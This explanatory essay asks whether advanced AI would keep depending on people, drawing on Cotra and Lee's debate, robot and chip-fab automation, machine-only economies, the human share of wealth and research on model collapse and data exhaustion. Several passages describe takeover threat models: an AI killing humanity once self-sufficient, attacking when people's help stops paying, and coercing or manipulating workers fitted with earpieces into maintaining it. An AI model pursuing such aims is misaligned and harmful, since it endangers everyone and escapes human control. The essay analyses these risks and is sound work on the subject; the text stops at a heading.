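An AI that wiped out humanity today would soon shut down too, because people make its chips, repair its data centres and supply its power. This dependence constrains an AI with almost any goal, because it has to keep running to pursue that goal.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines AI as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Lasting a few months on existing equipment would not count. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power plants. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres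 and power stations. They would also need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run a power station could still lose its electricity if people had always run the stations and it had too few robots to take over in time. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and equipment would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work.

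### From ore to electricity

Mining companies have automated a lot of driving. There were 3,832 driverless haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Singh, *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, 2026). At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 driverless trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). In September 2026 the Swedish company Sandvik unveiled a concept drill that has no cabin and changes its own bits with a robotic arm.

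People still maintain these machines, plan the digging and deal with anything unusual. Four-fifths of the driverless trucks are in China and Australia, and Singh reports that cost, regulation and a lack of skilled staff slow their spread. In *Underground automation's next era will keep people at the centre*, Schafrik (2026) expects underground mines to keep combining machines with human judgment.

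Chip factories (fabs) are further along. Machines already carry wafers between most steps at Samsung, while people maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the building, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a Korean newspaper report. Samsung has set up a team to give this remaining work to robots. It plans to choose partners this year, test the technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. The rivals Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly agreeing on charging standards for fab robots (Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Even a fab with no staff would depend on people elsewhere, including those at ASML and its thousands of suppliers.

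A solar farm runs with very few people, while a nuclear plant employs several hundred. Building any power plant still takes construction crews, and after a hurricane American power companies bring in thousands of line workers from other states to repair damaged lines. Robots do little of this work so far.

### What robots can do in 2026

Robots shaped like people could in principle take over many of these jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. The research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped about 25,000 of these humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Sellers 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). IDC thinks about 30 percent went into real work and the rest to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres.

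Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted only 19,100 humanoid shipments (TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026)), but more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechNode (2026). The two firms may define work differently, since a robot that greets visitors in a showroom could count as commercial. Their figures imply that between 7,500 and 13,400 humanoids started work in those six months, a tiny number compared with the human workforce.

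The jobs humanoid robots do are also narrow. At a warehouse in Georgia, a humanoid called Digit has moved more than 100,000 boxes. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. The warehouse operator GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Tesla has begun early production on a line meant to make a million humanoids a year, although Elon Musk expects it to take a year or longer to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

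The supply of parts limits how fast robot production can grow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, calculated that the world makes enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They concluded that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. People would therefore have to help build the robots that replaced them, at least at first. These estimates leave out robots that help to build other robots, which would speed up later growth.

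Market forecasts differ by several years. IDC expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032, with about 700,000 robots shipped for real-world work in 2035.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk. Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median estimate was fifty years.

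Lee's main reason is that physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had seen delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, but the company grew much less than he expected, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

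Lee and Cotra also disagree about what holds humanoids back. Lee points to the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Denain and Rivière offer her some support, noting that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

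Repairs are a harder problem. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Such a robot might never pay for itself, and the difficulty is greater for a self-sufficient AI, whose robots would have to repair one another. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a robot can work for 10,000 hours in its life, and building a new one takes 3,000 hours of robot work, including mining the metal and making the parts:

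| Hours between breakdowns | Robot hours per repair | Hours left for other work | New robots it could build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 9,500 | 3.2 |
| 150 | 50 | 6,667 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 100 | 3,333 | 1.1 |
| 150 | 120 | 2,000 | 0.7 |

A robot that breaks down every 150 hours can work non-stop for about a week between breakdowns. In the third row, each robot can barely replace itself, which leaves almost no time for making chips or running power stations. In the last row, the robot population shrinks no matter how clever the AI controlling it is. An owner could still profit from these robots if people did the repairs, so rising sales would not prove that robots could manage without people.

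Lee also stresses knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan have such knowledge, for example of which settings keep a particular machine working. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

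Samsung's new platform shares live production data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeds the data into an AI model, according to Saleem (2026) in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*. Suppliers can then diagnose some faults without sending a technician, but machine readings may still miss much of what technicians notice and do by hand.

Lee doubted that automating fabs would pay very well. It would save the wages of thousands of workers, but he was not sure the fabs would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC can produce, so the main gain would come from building more fabs. The evidence favours Cotra on this point. American chip plants could be short of up to 157,000 workers by 2030 (Morales 2026, *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*), and Samsung aims to run its fabs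 without people by the same year.

The incentive to automate is weaker for the thousands of less profitable products that chipmaking also needs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make them. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and people to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. According to Sellers, the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoid robots into regular use in factories and supply chains by 2028.

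Companies have the motive that Cotra describes, but humanoids are still as limited as Lee thought. That could change quickly if Cotra is right that their main weakness is cognitive, because AI is improving much faster than motors and gears. Even Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years.

A very advanced AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks it could direct laboratory work to design microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee thinks this could take decades. Observers would not be able to foresee it from robot sales figures.

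### How much AI would lose without people

AI that could survive without people might still gain from working with them. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, later set out three stages in the automation of an industry. Suppose the industry that makes and runs AI produces 100 units with people and AI working together. It reaches "adequacy" when AI alone could produce anything at all. It reaches "parity" when AI alone could produce more than people alone. It reaches "supremacy" when AI alone could produce more than 100 units, because feeding and supervising people would take away more output than their work adds.

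An AI that had only just become self-sufficient could survive killing everyone but might lose almost all its output. At supremacy that loss disappears. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because the definition of supremacy already counts the resources needed to support people. Commercial peace would matter most between self-sufficiency and supremacy, though an AI could still decide to attack then if it wanted people's land and energy more than their help.

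Cotra thinks this period could be short. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. AI would then learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today, and reaching the same stages in production would mainly require building enough machines and installing AI in enough places.

### Needing some people

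Well before robots could do everything, AI might need only a limited human workforce. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. The workers would do physical work that required little expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people cheaply.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers AI systems would need. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people, but she thinks millions of robots with only thousands of human helpers could one day be enough. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the work is spread out. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but the last 1 percent would need a person at that mine. Other workers would have to climb poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to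 connect them.

Even a workforce of twenty million would be only about one in 400 of the world's population. If each worker depended on nine others, such as farmers, doctors and family members, the total would be 200 million, or about one in 40. An AI that needed these people would have a reason to keep them alive, but that reason would not extend to anyone else. If it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough volunteers. Cotra considers the number of people an AI would need very important for judging the risk of a takeover.

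Cotra points out that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into maintaining them, and could control the world while still depending on people for physical work. Skill does not reliably protect workers from coercion. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev, for example, designed the Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner.

Workers who are both needed and free can win large bonuses, as Samsung's did in 2026. They threatened strikes that would have disrupted the company's fabs, and it agreed to pay them 10.5 percent of its operating profits as a bonus if profits are high enough. Saleem puts this year's bonus at about 600 million won ($400,000) for each worker in the memory division. Unlike most foreign workers in the Gulf states, Samsung's workers were hard to replace and could legally strike. An AI that ruled by force could ban strikes, and the earpieces would make each worker easier to watch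 and replace.

### Automation and trade between states

The same machines could weaken the ties between countries. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and states rely less on foreign trade. Each government sees other countries as expendable and prepares for war, which alarms the others. In another scenario, a robotics company learns to supply itself and comes into conflict with its own government.

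Trade in 2026 does not yet resemble these imagined futures. Automation has so far created new kinds of dependence, on foreign robots and their parts. Chinese companies made about 95 percent of the humanoid robots in IDC's count, and China's robot exports are growing faster, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A gold mine in Nevada uses driverless trucks from the Japanese company Komatsu, and an African customer has ordered driverless drills worth 380 million kronor from the Swedish firm Epiroc. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that the United States cannot match the scale of China's AI industry without its allies.

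Earlier automation did not reduce trade either. Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that in industries where rich countries used more robots, they imported more from poorer countries, and their exports to those countries grew even more. But those robots did only some of the work in a factory, so the finding may not apply to machines that can do nearly all of it.

Countries buy goods from abroad partly because of labour shortages and high wages at home, and capable robots would remove both reasons. The United States could then staff more of its own chip plants and depend less on Taiwan. Robots cannot change where ore deposits are, but they might make it cheaper for other countries to refine their own rare earths.

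## Human customers and the machine economy

If machines did most of the work, most people would have no wages and so would buy very little. Many people conclude that AI will always need humanity, because someone has to buy what it makes. If they are right, even a self-sufficient AI would lose something by fighting its customers.

### The circular flow of income

In the simplest picture of an economy, firms pay wages and profits to households, and households spend this income on what the firms make. Economists call this the circular flow of income. One person's spending is another person's income, so a cut at any point can spread around the circle. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and the shops they used lose sales and lay off staff.

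A single firm has little reason to stop this. It keeps all the wages it saves by automating, while the loss of its former workers' spending is spread across many firms. In a market with 20 competitors, each firm bears about a twentieth of the damage it does to demand. The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas call this the AI layoff trap.

But households are not the only buyers. A family buys bread in order to eat it, whereas a baker buys flour and an oven in order to make bread. Economists call the bread a consumption good. The flour is an intermediate good, because baking uses it up, and the oven is a capital good, because it lasts. Spending on capital goods can replace spending by households, as in this invented economy that produces 100 units a year:

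| | Wages | Profits | Goods people consume | New machines and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 75 | 25 |
| After full automation | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Firms sell everything they make in both rows. In the second row, the owners spend a tenth of their profits on themselves and use the rest to buy equipment from other firms.

In the interview with Patel, Imas discussed a widely read scenario in which automation destroys white-collar salaries and the economy shrinks for lack of demand. Imas said this would require the owners of AI to reach a fixed limit on what they want to consume and not invest the rest of their income. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, concludes that these conditions are probably unrealistic. Sudden layoffs could still cause a recession, since investors often hold back while sales are falling. That would be a reason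 to automate more slowly, but it would not make human customers permanently necessary.

Customers are valuable to a seller only for what their money will buy. An AI that sold people films and medicines would gain whatever it could buy with their money, such as land, energy or repairs. If people supplied none of these and lived on payments funded by taxing the AI, their purchases would only return the AI's own money. Losing such customers in a war would not make it poorer, and it would keep the goods it would otherwise have sold them.

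### An economy that sells to itself

Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) contains the strongest reply to the argument from customers. Firms that own AI and robots could buy energy, chips and repairs from one another, and this machine economy could grow even if no person consumed anything.

The idea goes back to the 1930s, when the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy as a set of processes that turn some goods into others. Workers matter in the model only because production uses up the food and other necessities they live on. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains the central problem of finding the largest growth factor that every good can sustain at once. The economy expands if that factor is above 1 and contracts if it is below 1.

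In a simple example with two firms, one makes robots, which wear out after a year, and the other makes energy. The robot firm turns 1 robot and 2 units of energy into 4 new robots. The energy firm turns 1 robot and 1 unit of energy into 6 units of energy.

| Year | Robots | Energy | Robots each firm uses | Energy the robot firm uses | Energy the energy firm uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
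| 2 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Everything doubles each year. If a robot sells for 2 units of energy, both firms also double their money each year. In the first year, the robot firm sells the energy firm 50 robots for 100 units of energy, exactly as much as the robot firm needs. Each firm is the other's customer, and no person buys anything.

Human consumption slows growth in this economy. If people take a fifth of each year's robots and energy for their own use and give nothing in return, the economy grows by 60 percent a year instead of 100 percent. If they take half, it stops growing.

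### How fast a real one could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, applied the idea to American industry. Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The longer calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

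If firms reinvested all output, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. This estimate allows for the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining, and construction delays, and assumes factories run as hard as they would in wartime. If people consumed a share of output that economists consider reasonable, doubling would take about 2.2 years. Human consumption would therefore roughly halve the growth rate, but growth would still be fast.

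The economy that grows fastest would also look very different from today's, which produces many services and consumer goods. Machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent. The United States would need several years to make this change, so human customers would matter for longer than you would expect from the final growth rate.

The calculation has limits, but none of them restores the need for human buyers. It assumes that robots and AI can do every job, which they cannot yet do, and that no other technology improves, which makes it cautious in one respect. Natural resources are a more serious limit. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and an economy running on solar or nuclear power would grow more slowly.

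Competition could also push consumption down. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, doubling in about ten months. If one reinvested everything and the other consumed half its output, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. A government or firm that kept supplying many human customers could fall behind one that did not.

### Does growth need someone to enjoy it?

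In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that AI able to found companies and do research would increase both the supply of goods and the demand for them, as a growing human population does. Readers objected in the comments that machines buying machines may seem pointless unless someone eventually enjoys the result.

One reader cited Say's law, the principle that people can buy things only because they or others have produced something to exchange. On this view, extra demand for AI has to come from somewhere. Byrnes answered that a larger population both produces and buys more, and that the same would be true of a larger population of AIs.

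Another reader replied that people can consume, meaning they want some things for reasons other than making more money later, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes pointed to Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year of his Amazon fortune on the rocket company Blue Origin. An economy would not collapse if everyone spent their money on such projects instead of films and cars. AIs might not want films, but they could pursue a cure for cancer or, if misaligned, build enormous paperclip factories.

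The reader still objected that if every large listed company spent all its funds on rockets with no prospect of profit, investors would write down their shares and people would call the result an economic collapse. Byrnes thought this was only a matter of accounting. Where slavery was legal, food for enslaved farm workers presumably counted as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. Once those workers were free, the same food would have counted as consumption.

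The reader is right about firms that people own, because their shares are worth only what they will eventually pay out to people. But Byrnes is right that mines, power stations and factories could keep expanding after those shares had become worthless. Byrnes's point is the one that matters for lasting peace, because an AI deciding whether to fight would care about the machines it could run, not about human share prices.

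Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, takes a similar view in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), arguing that if AIs owned capital and had goals of their own, economists should probably count their spending as consumption. Official statistics might not show the change. Trammell told Patel that GDP includes only consumption and investment, so a self-copying spacecraft would appear in it differently if the craft legally owned itself. Trammell thought labour's share of income, as economists usually measure it, could stay high even in a world with such machines.

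Fast growth would not show whether the machine economy was meant to benefit people. According to what economists call turnpike theorems, the best route to a distant goal stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of the way. A government that planned to give everyone a comfortable life in fifty years might therefore spend most of that time building machines to build machines, just as an AI that never meant to give people anything would.

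### The human share of wealth

Sharma finds that when the economy grows at its maximum rate, people's share of wealth shrinks at the rate at which they spend out of their wealth. Suppose people and machine-owned firms earn the same return, the firms reinvest everything, and people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year. Relative to the firms' wealth, human wealth then falls by 3 percent a year and halves in about 23 years. The economy's growth rate makes no difference, because growth raises both kinds of wealth equally.

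The human share of the total halves that quickly only once it is small. While people still own most of the economy, their spending slows its growth too, and their share falls more gradually:

| Human share at the start | After 23 years | After 46 years | After 92 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.7% |

People could become far richer while this happened. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year, their wealth would rise more than 200-fold in the first 23 years. But they would be bidding against much richer machine owners for things in fixed supply, such as land.

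People's share of the total falls only if something other than people owns the rest. If people own every firm, their spending slows growth, but they still own 100 percent of a smaller total. AI systems cannot own property today, so the decline Sharma describes has not begun. It would begin under Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights. Those rights would give an AI a reason to trade, but they would also let it save more than people do, so its wealth would gradually outgrow theirs.

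A similar process could concentrate wealth among a few people first. Trammell pointed out to Patel that people who never tire of accumulating save the most and should eventually own most of the wealth. In the past, great fortunes broke up because their owners died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. A trust run by an AI, or an owner who lived much longer, could keep a fortune intact. Imas replied that most rich people eventually want other things, such as admiration, but conceded that a few exceptions might be enough to concentrate wealth in this way.

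### Machines that favour machines

People could also lose control over what the economy produces while still owning it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that seek only profit and use AI to automate production. In the model, AI can make either goods for people or more AI. Some machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and firms cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended.

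The machines that multiply faster spread, and market prices no longer direct resources to what people want. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution posted in 2023, human consumption falls to "catastrophic levels" in the only stable outcome. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, describe the end state as AI making AI while human consumption falls to zero.

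This contradicts a basic theorem of economics, which holds that, under certain conditions, competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. People in the model have money that firms want, but this does not protect them because firms cannot tell which machines they are using. The model describes where an economy would end up but not how soon, and real engineers can inspect and replace machines. The result is therefore best read as a warning about transparency, since customers' refusal to buy from a harmful system works only if someone can identify that system.

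### Who pays for AI now

Today's AI companies depend on human customers, though to different degrees. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had annual recurring revenue of about $13 billion, roughly 70 percent of it from ordinary people paying for ChatGPT. Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses that year. Sales have grown several-fold since then. A personal subscription is direct human demand, while a business that uses AI to write software or answer its customers is buying an intermediate good, so its demand depends on what its own customers want.

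Spending on computing depends more on expected sales than on current ones. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and that the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. Investors and lenders cover the difference because they expect people and businesses to buy much more AI later. Some of the money already moves between AI companies and their suppliers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips.

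These deals resemble those between the two firms that sell each other robots and energy, but OpenAI and Nvidia, unlike those firms, could not carry on if every person stopped buying. They have to pay human staff and suppliers, and their investors want a return they can spend. The spending on computing therefore reflects human demand, much of which has not yet appeared.

AI agents that shop for people are harder to classify. Hadfield and Koh cite Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that could click, scroll and type in a web browser. They call agents that choose or buy for someone proxy consumers, and they expect them to make it easier to compare prices. But no one can specify all their preferences in advance, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing.

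If these mistakes are random and unrelated, and each buyer is small, they cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or a seller learns to manipulate them, prices will partly reflect the agents' biases. This need not hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes change demand in a way that lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off.

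*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) distinguishes three cases. When people use an AI as a tool, they make the choices and receive the benefits. When an AI chooses on someone's behalf, the AI makes the choice, but the person's welfare is what counts. An AI whose own welfare might count could be a consumer in its own right. Agents like Operator belong to the second case. Their purchases represent human demand only while their owners supply the money and can notice and correct bad choices.

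### When buying power restrains AI

People who own AI companies have more influence over the machine economy than people who only buy from it. Owners can insist that firms make things for people even if this slows growth. But most people own little that would gain value from AI. Patel noted that the average American's main asset is a house, whose value depends mostly on being near other people. Imas therefore sees some merit in giving everyone shares, which people would own outright, whereas a government could cancel a monthly payment. Choosing the shares is difficult because a fund could miss the few companies that end up with most of the profits. Trammell considers this problem manageable, since private companies account for well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies above a small size.

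If AI systems could own property, the law would have to do more. Suppose a government taxed machine-owned wealth at 1 percent a year and gave the money to people, who spent 3 percent of their own wealth each year. Under the assumptions of the ownership example, the human share of wealth would settle at one third, whatever it was at the start. In general, it would settle at the tax rate divided by the spending rate. If people owned almost everything at the start, a 3 percent tax would therefore be needed to keep their share from falling far. The tax would work only while the government could enforce it against the owners of the machines and still wanted to, and it might want to less once it had little need of its citizens.

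Customers can also influence how AI behaves by choosing what to pay for, but only under narrow conditions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that spread or die out depending partly on how much support people give them. Helping people uses up an AI's resources, so helpful systems win out only if people direct their support to them specifically. If people support helpful and unhelpful systems alike, the unhelpful ones get the benefit without spending those resources.

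Lo and Zhao find that when the only support people give AI systems is repair after failures, helpful behaviour dies out if people judge the systems too inaccurately or if AI can repair itself well enough. Either condition is sufficient on its own. Judging takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Shoppers face the same temptation when a badly behaved AI service is cheaper. The model is evolutionary and includes no AI that plans or bargains, but it suggests that customers have the most influence while AI still needs them and they can tell good systems from bad ones.

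A machine economy could also serve people because its designers gave it that goal. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, imagines production with no human workers or managers, in which machines try to maximise the value of what people consume, measured by the prices people pay. People's purchases would therefore guide what the machines make. Goods that people never buy, such as industrial robots, would have no market price, so the machines would value them by what they add to the things people do buy, using a method that the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939.

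In the example of the two firms, a robot is worth 2 units of energy because it helps make more robots and energy. In McAllester's economy, if people wanted only energy, a robot would be worth the energy it helped deliver to them, and a robot that only made more robots forever would be worth nothing. A robot's value could differ between the two economies even if their factories were identical, because the factories would serve different goals.

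McAllester notes that purchases would reflect people's wants better if everyone had the same basic income, because otherwise the wants of the rich count for more. He leaves open whether such an economy would keep its goal as it developed. The danger in Ely and Szentes's model is that it would not. If it did, people would not need to offer the machines anything in return. The machines would use people's spending to decide what to make, and would make it because they valued serving people.

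## Fresh human data

In McAllester's economy, the machines learn what to make from what people buy. Purchases are one kind of human data, and many people expect AI to always need such data, even if it stops needing human workers and customers. Today's language models learned most of what they know by predicting trillions of words written by people. If later models could not improve without new human writing, judgement and behaviour, an AI that aimed to improve would have a lasting reason to keep the peace with people.

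### When models learn from models

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They then used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for nine generations.

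"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured each language model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training on real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Training each later generation on text from the previous model then raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were different colours.

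This loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models is called model collapse. One cause is sampling. Suppose one article in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 articles. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it, and the next model has no way to learn about the bird. Each model also makes mistakes that the next one learns as if they were true.

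Shumailov and colleagues concluded that data about genuine human interactions would become more valuable, and that companies with text from before AI filled the web would have an advantage. But performance fell only slightly in a second version of the experiment, where they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the first version was unrealistic, because developers add new data to what they already have. They trained a series of small language models on 470 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple children's stories. When they replaced the dataset with each generation's output, the models got steadily worse. When they instead added the output to the original stories, later models did as well as the first or better. A larger dataset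 alone did not explain this, because models still got worse when the dataset grew but contained only AI output.

They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. If generation *i* adds as much data as the first did, its data makes up only 1/*i* of the total. Its random errors therefore shift the model only 1/*i* as far, which adds at most 1/*i*² to the squared error. The table compares the error with that of a model trained once on real data:

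| Generations | New data replaces old | Growing dataset, all synthetic | New data added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | At most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | At most 1.63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | At most 1.64 |

The result was weaker for images. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse when synthetic pictures were added to the real ones, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

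GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as the "real" data in the language experiment. The experiment therefore supports keeping a fixed original dataset, but it does not show that people have to keep writing. An AI company that saved a copy of the web already has such a dataset.

### Synthetic data at scale

Developers have since used synthetic text on a far larger scale. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale training and found that the benefits of the right kind of synthetic text, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, could outweigh the loss of variety. Training on textbook-style synthetic text still showed signs of collapse. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, mixing synthetic and real data can make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on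 real data alone.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a review, describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that models collapse when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but also argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this result. The two findings are compatible because a model could stop improving with more data without getting worse from one generation to the next.

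Most synthetic text is human text that a model has rewritten. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents, for example by turning a page into questions and answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

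Rewriting scarce text can make it much more useful for training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gave small models only a tenth of the text they would normally need. Training on rewritten versions of this text was worth up to 5.2 times as much unique data as training on repeated copies of the original. *It's All Training* (2026) trained small models only on synthetic text made from sources such as Wikipedia. They beat other models of their size on a test of factual accuracy while using between a tenth and a 140th as many tokens. One of them declined to answer questions about 67 percent of the subjects missing from its sources, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on web text.

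These methods still depend on human knowledge, but developers already have much of it stored and can reuse it. They are least reliable for rare material. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that model collapse would hurt speakers of less common languages most, because there is little real text to keep and automatic filters may mistake unusual writing for machine output.

### When public text runs out

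In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when AI developers would have used all the public text that people have written. In a later revision, they estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text. At about 4 bytes per token, that is more than 400 trillion tokens, and their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty, gives a median of 510 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training, but models can usefully be trained on the same text several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, although the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

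The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 332 trillion in 2028, close to the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach this limit between 2026 and 2032.

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* explains that two discoveries pushed the date back. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than books and papers, and training on repeated text did less harm than researchers had thought.

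The revised forecast is harder to check because the largest developers no longer publish the size of their datasets. *K2-Horizon*'s 22 trillion tokens, many of them synthetic, are well below the 58 trillion that the trend implies for this year. Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers say the good public text is already exhausted. Either way, AI has kept improving quickly. Epoch AI expected new techniques to overcome a shortage, and so far it has been right. But it also expected AI companies to spend more on data than on computing if data became the bottleneck, and that has not happened.

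New human writing adds little to the stock of text available for training AI. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has produced more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. If everyone stopped publishing, a developer would lose at most a tenth of its potential training text in the first year.

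### Answers that a computer can check

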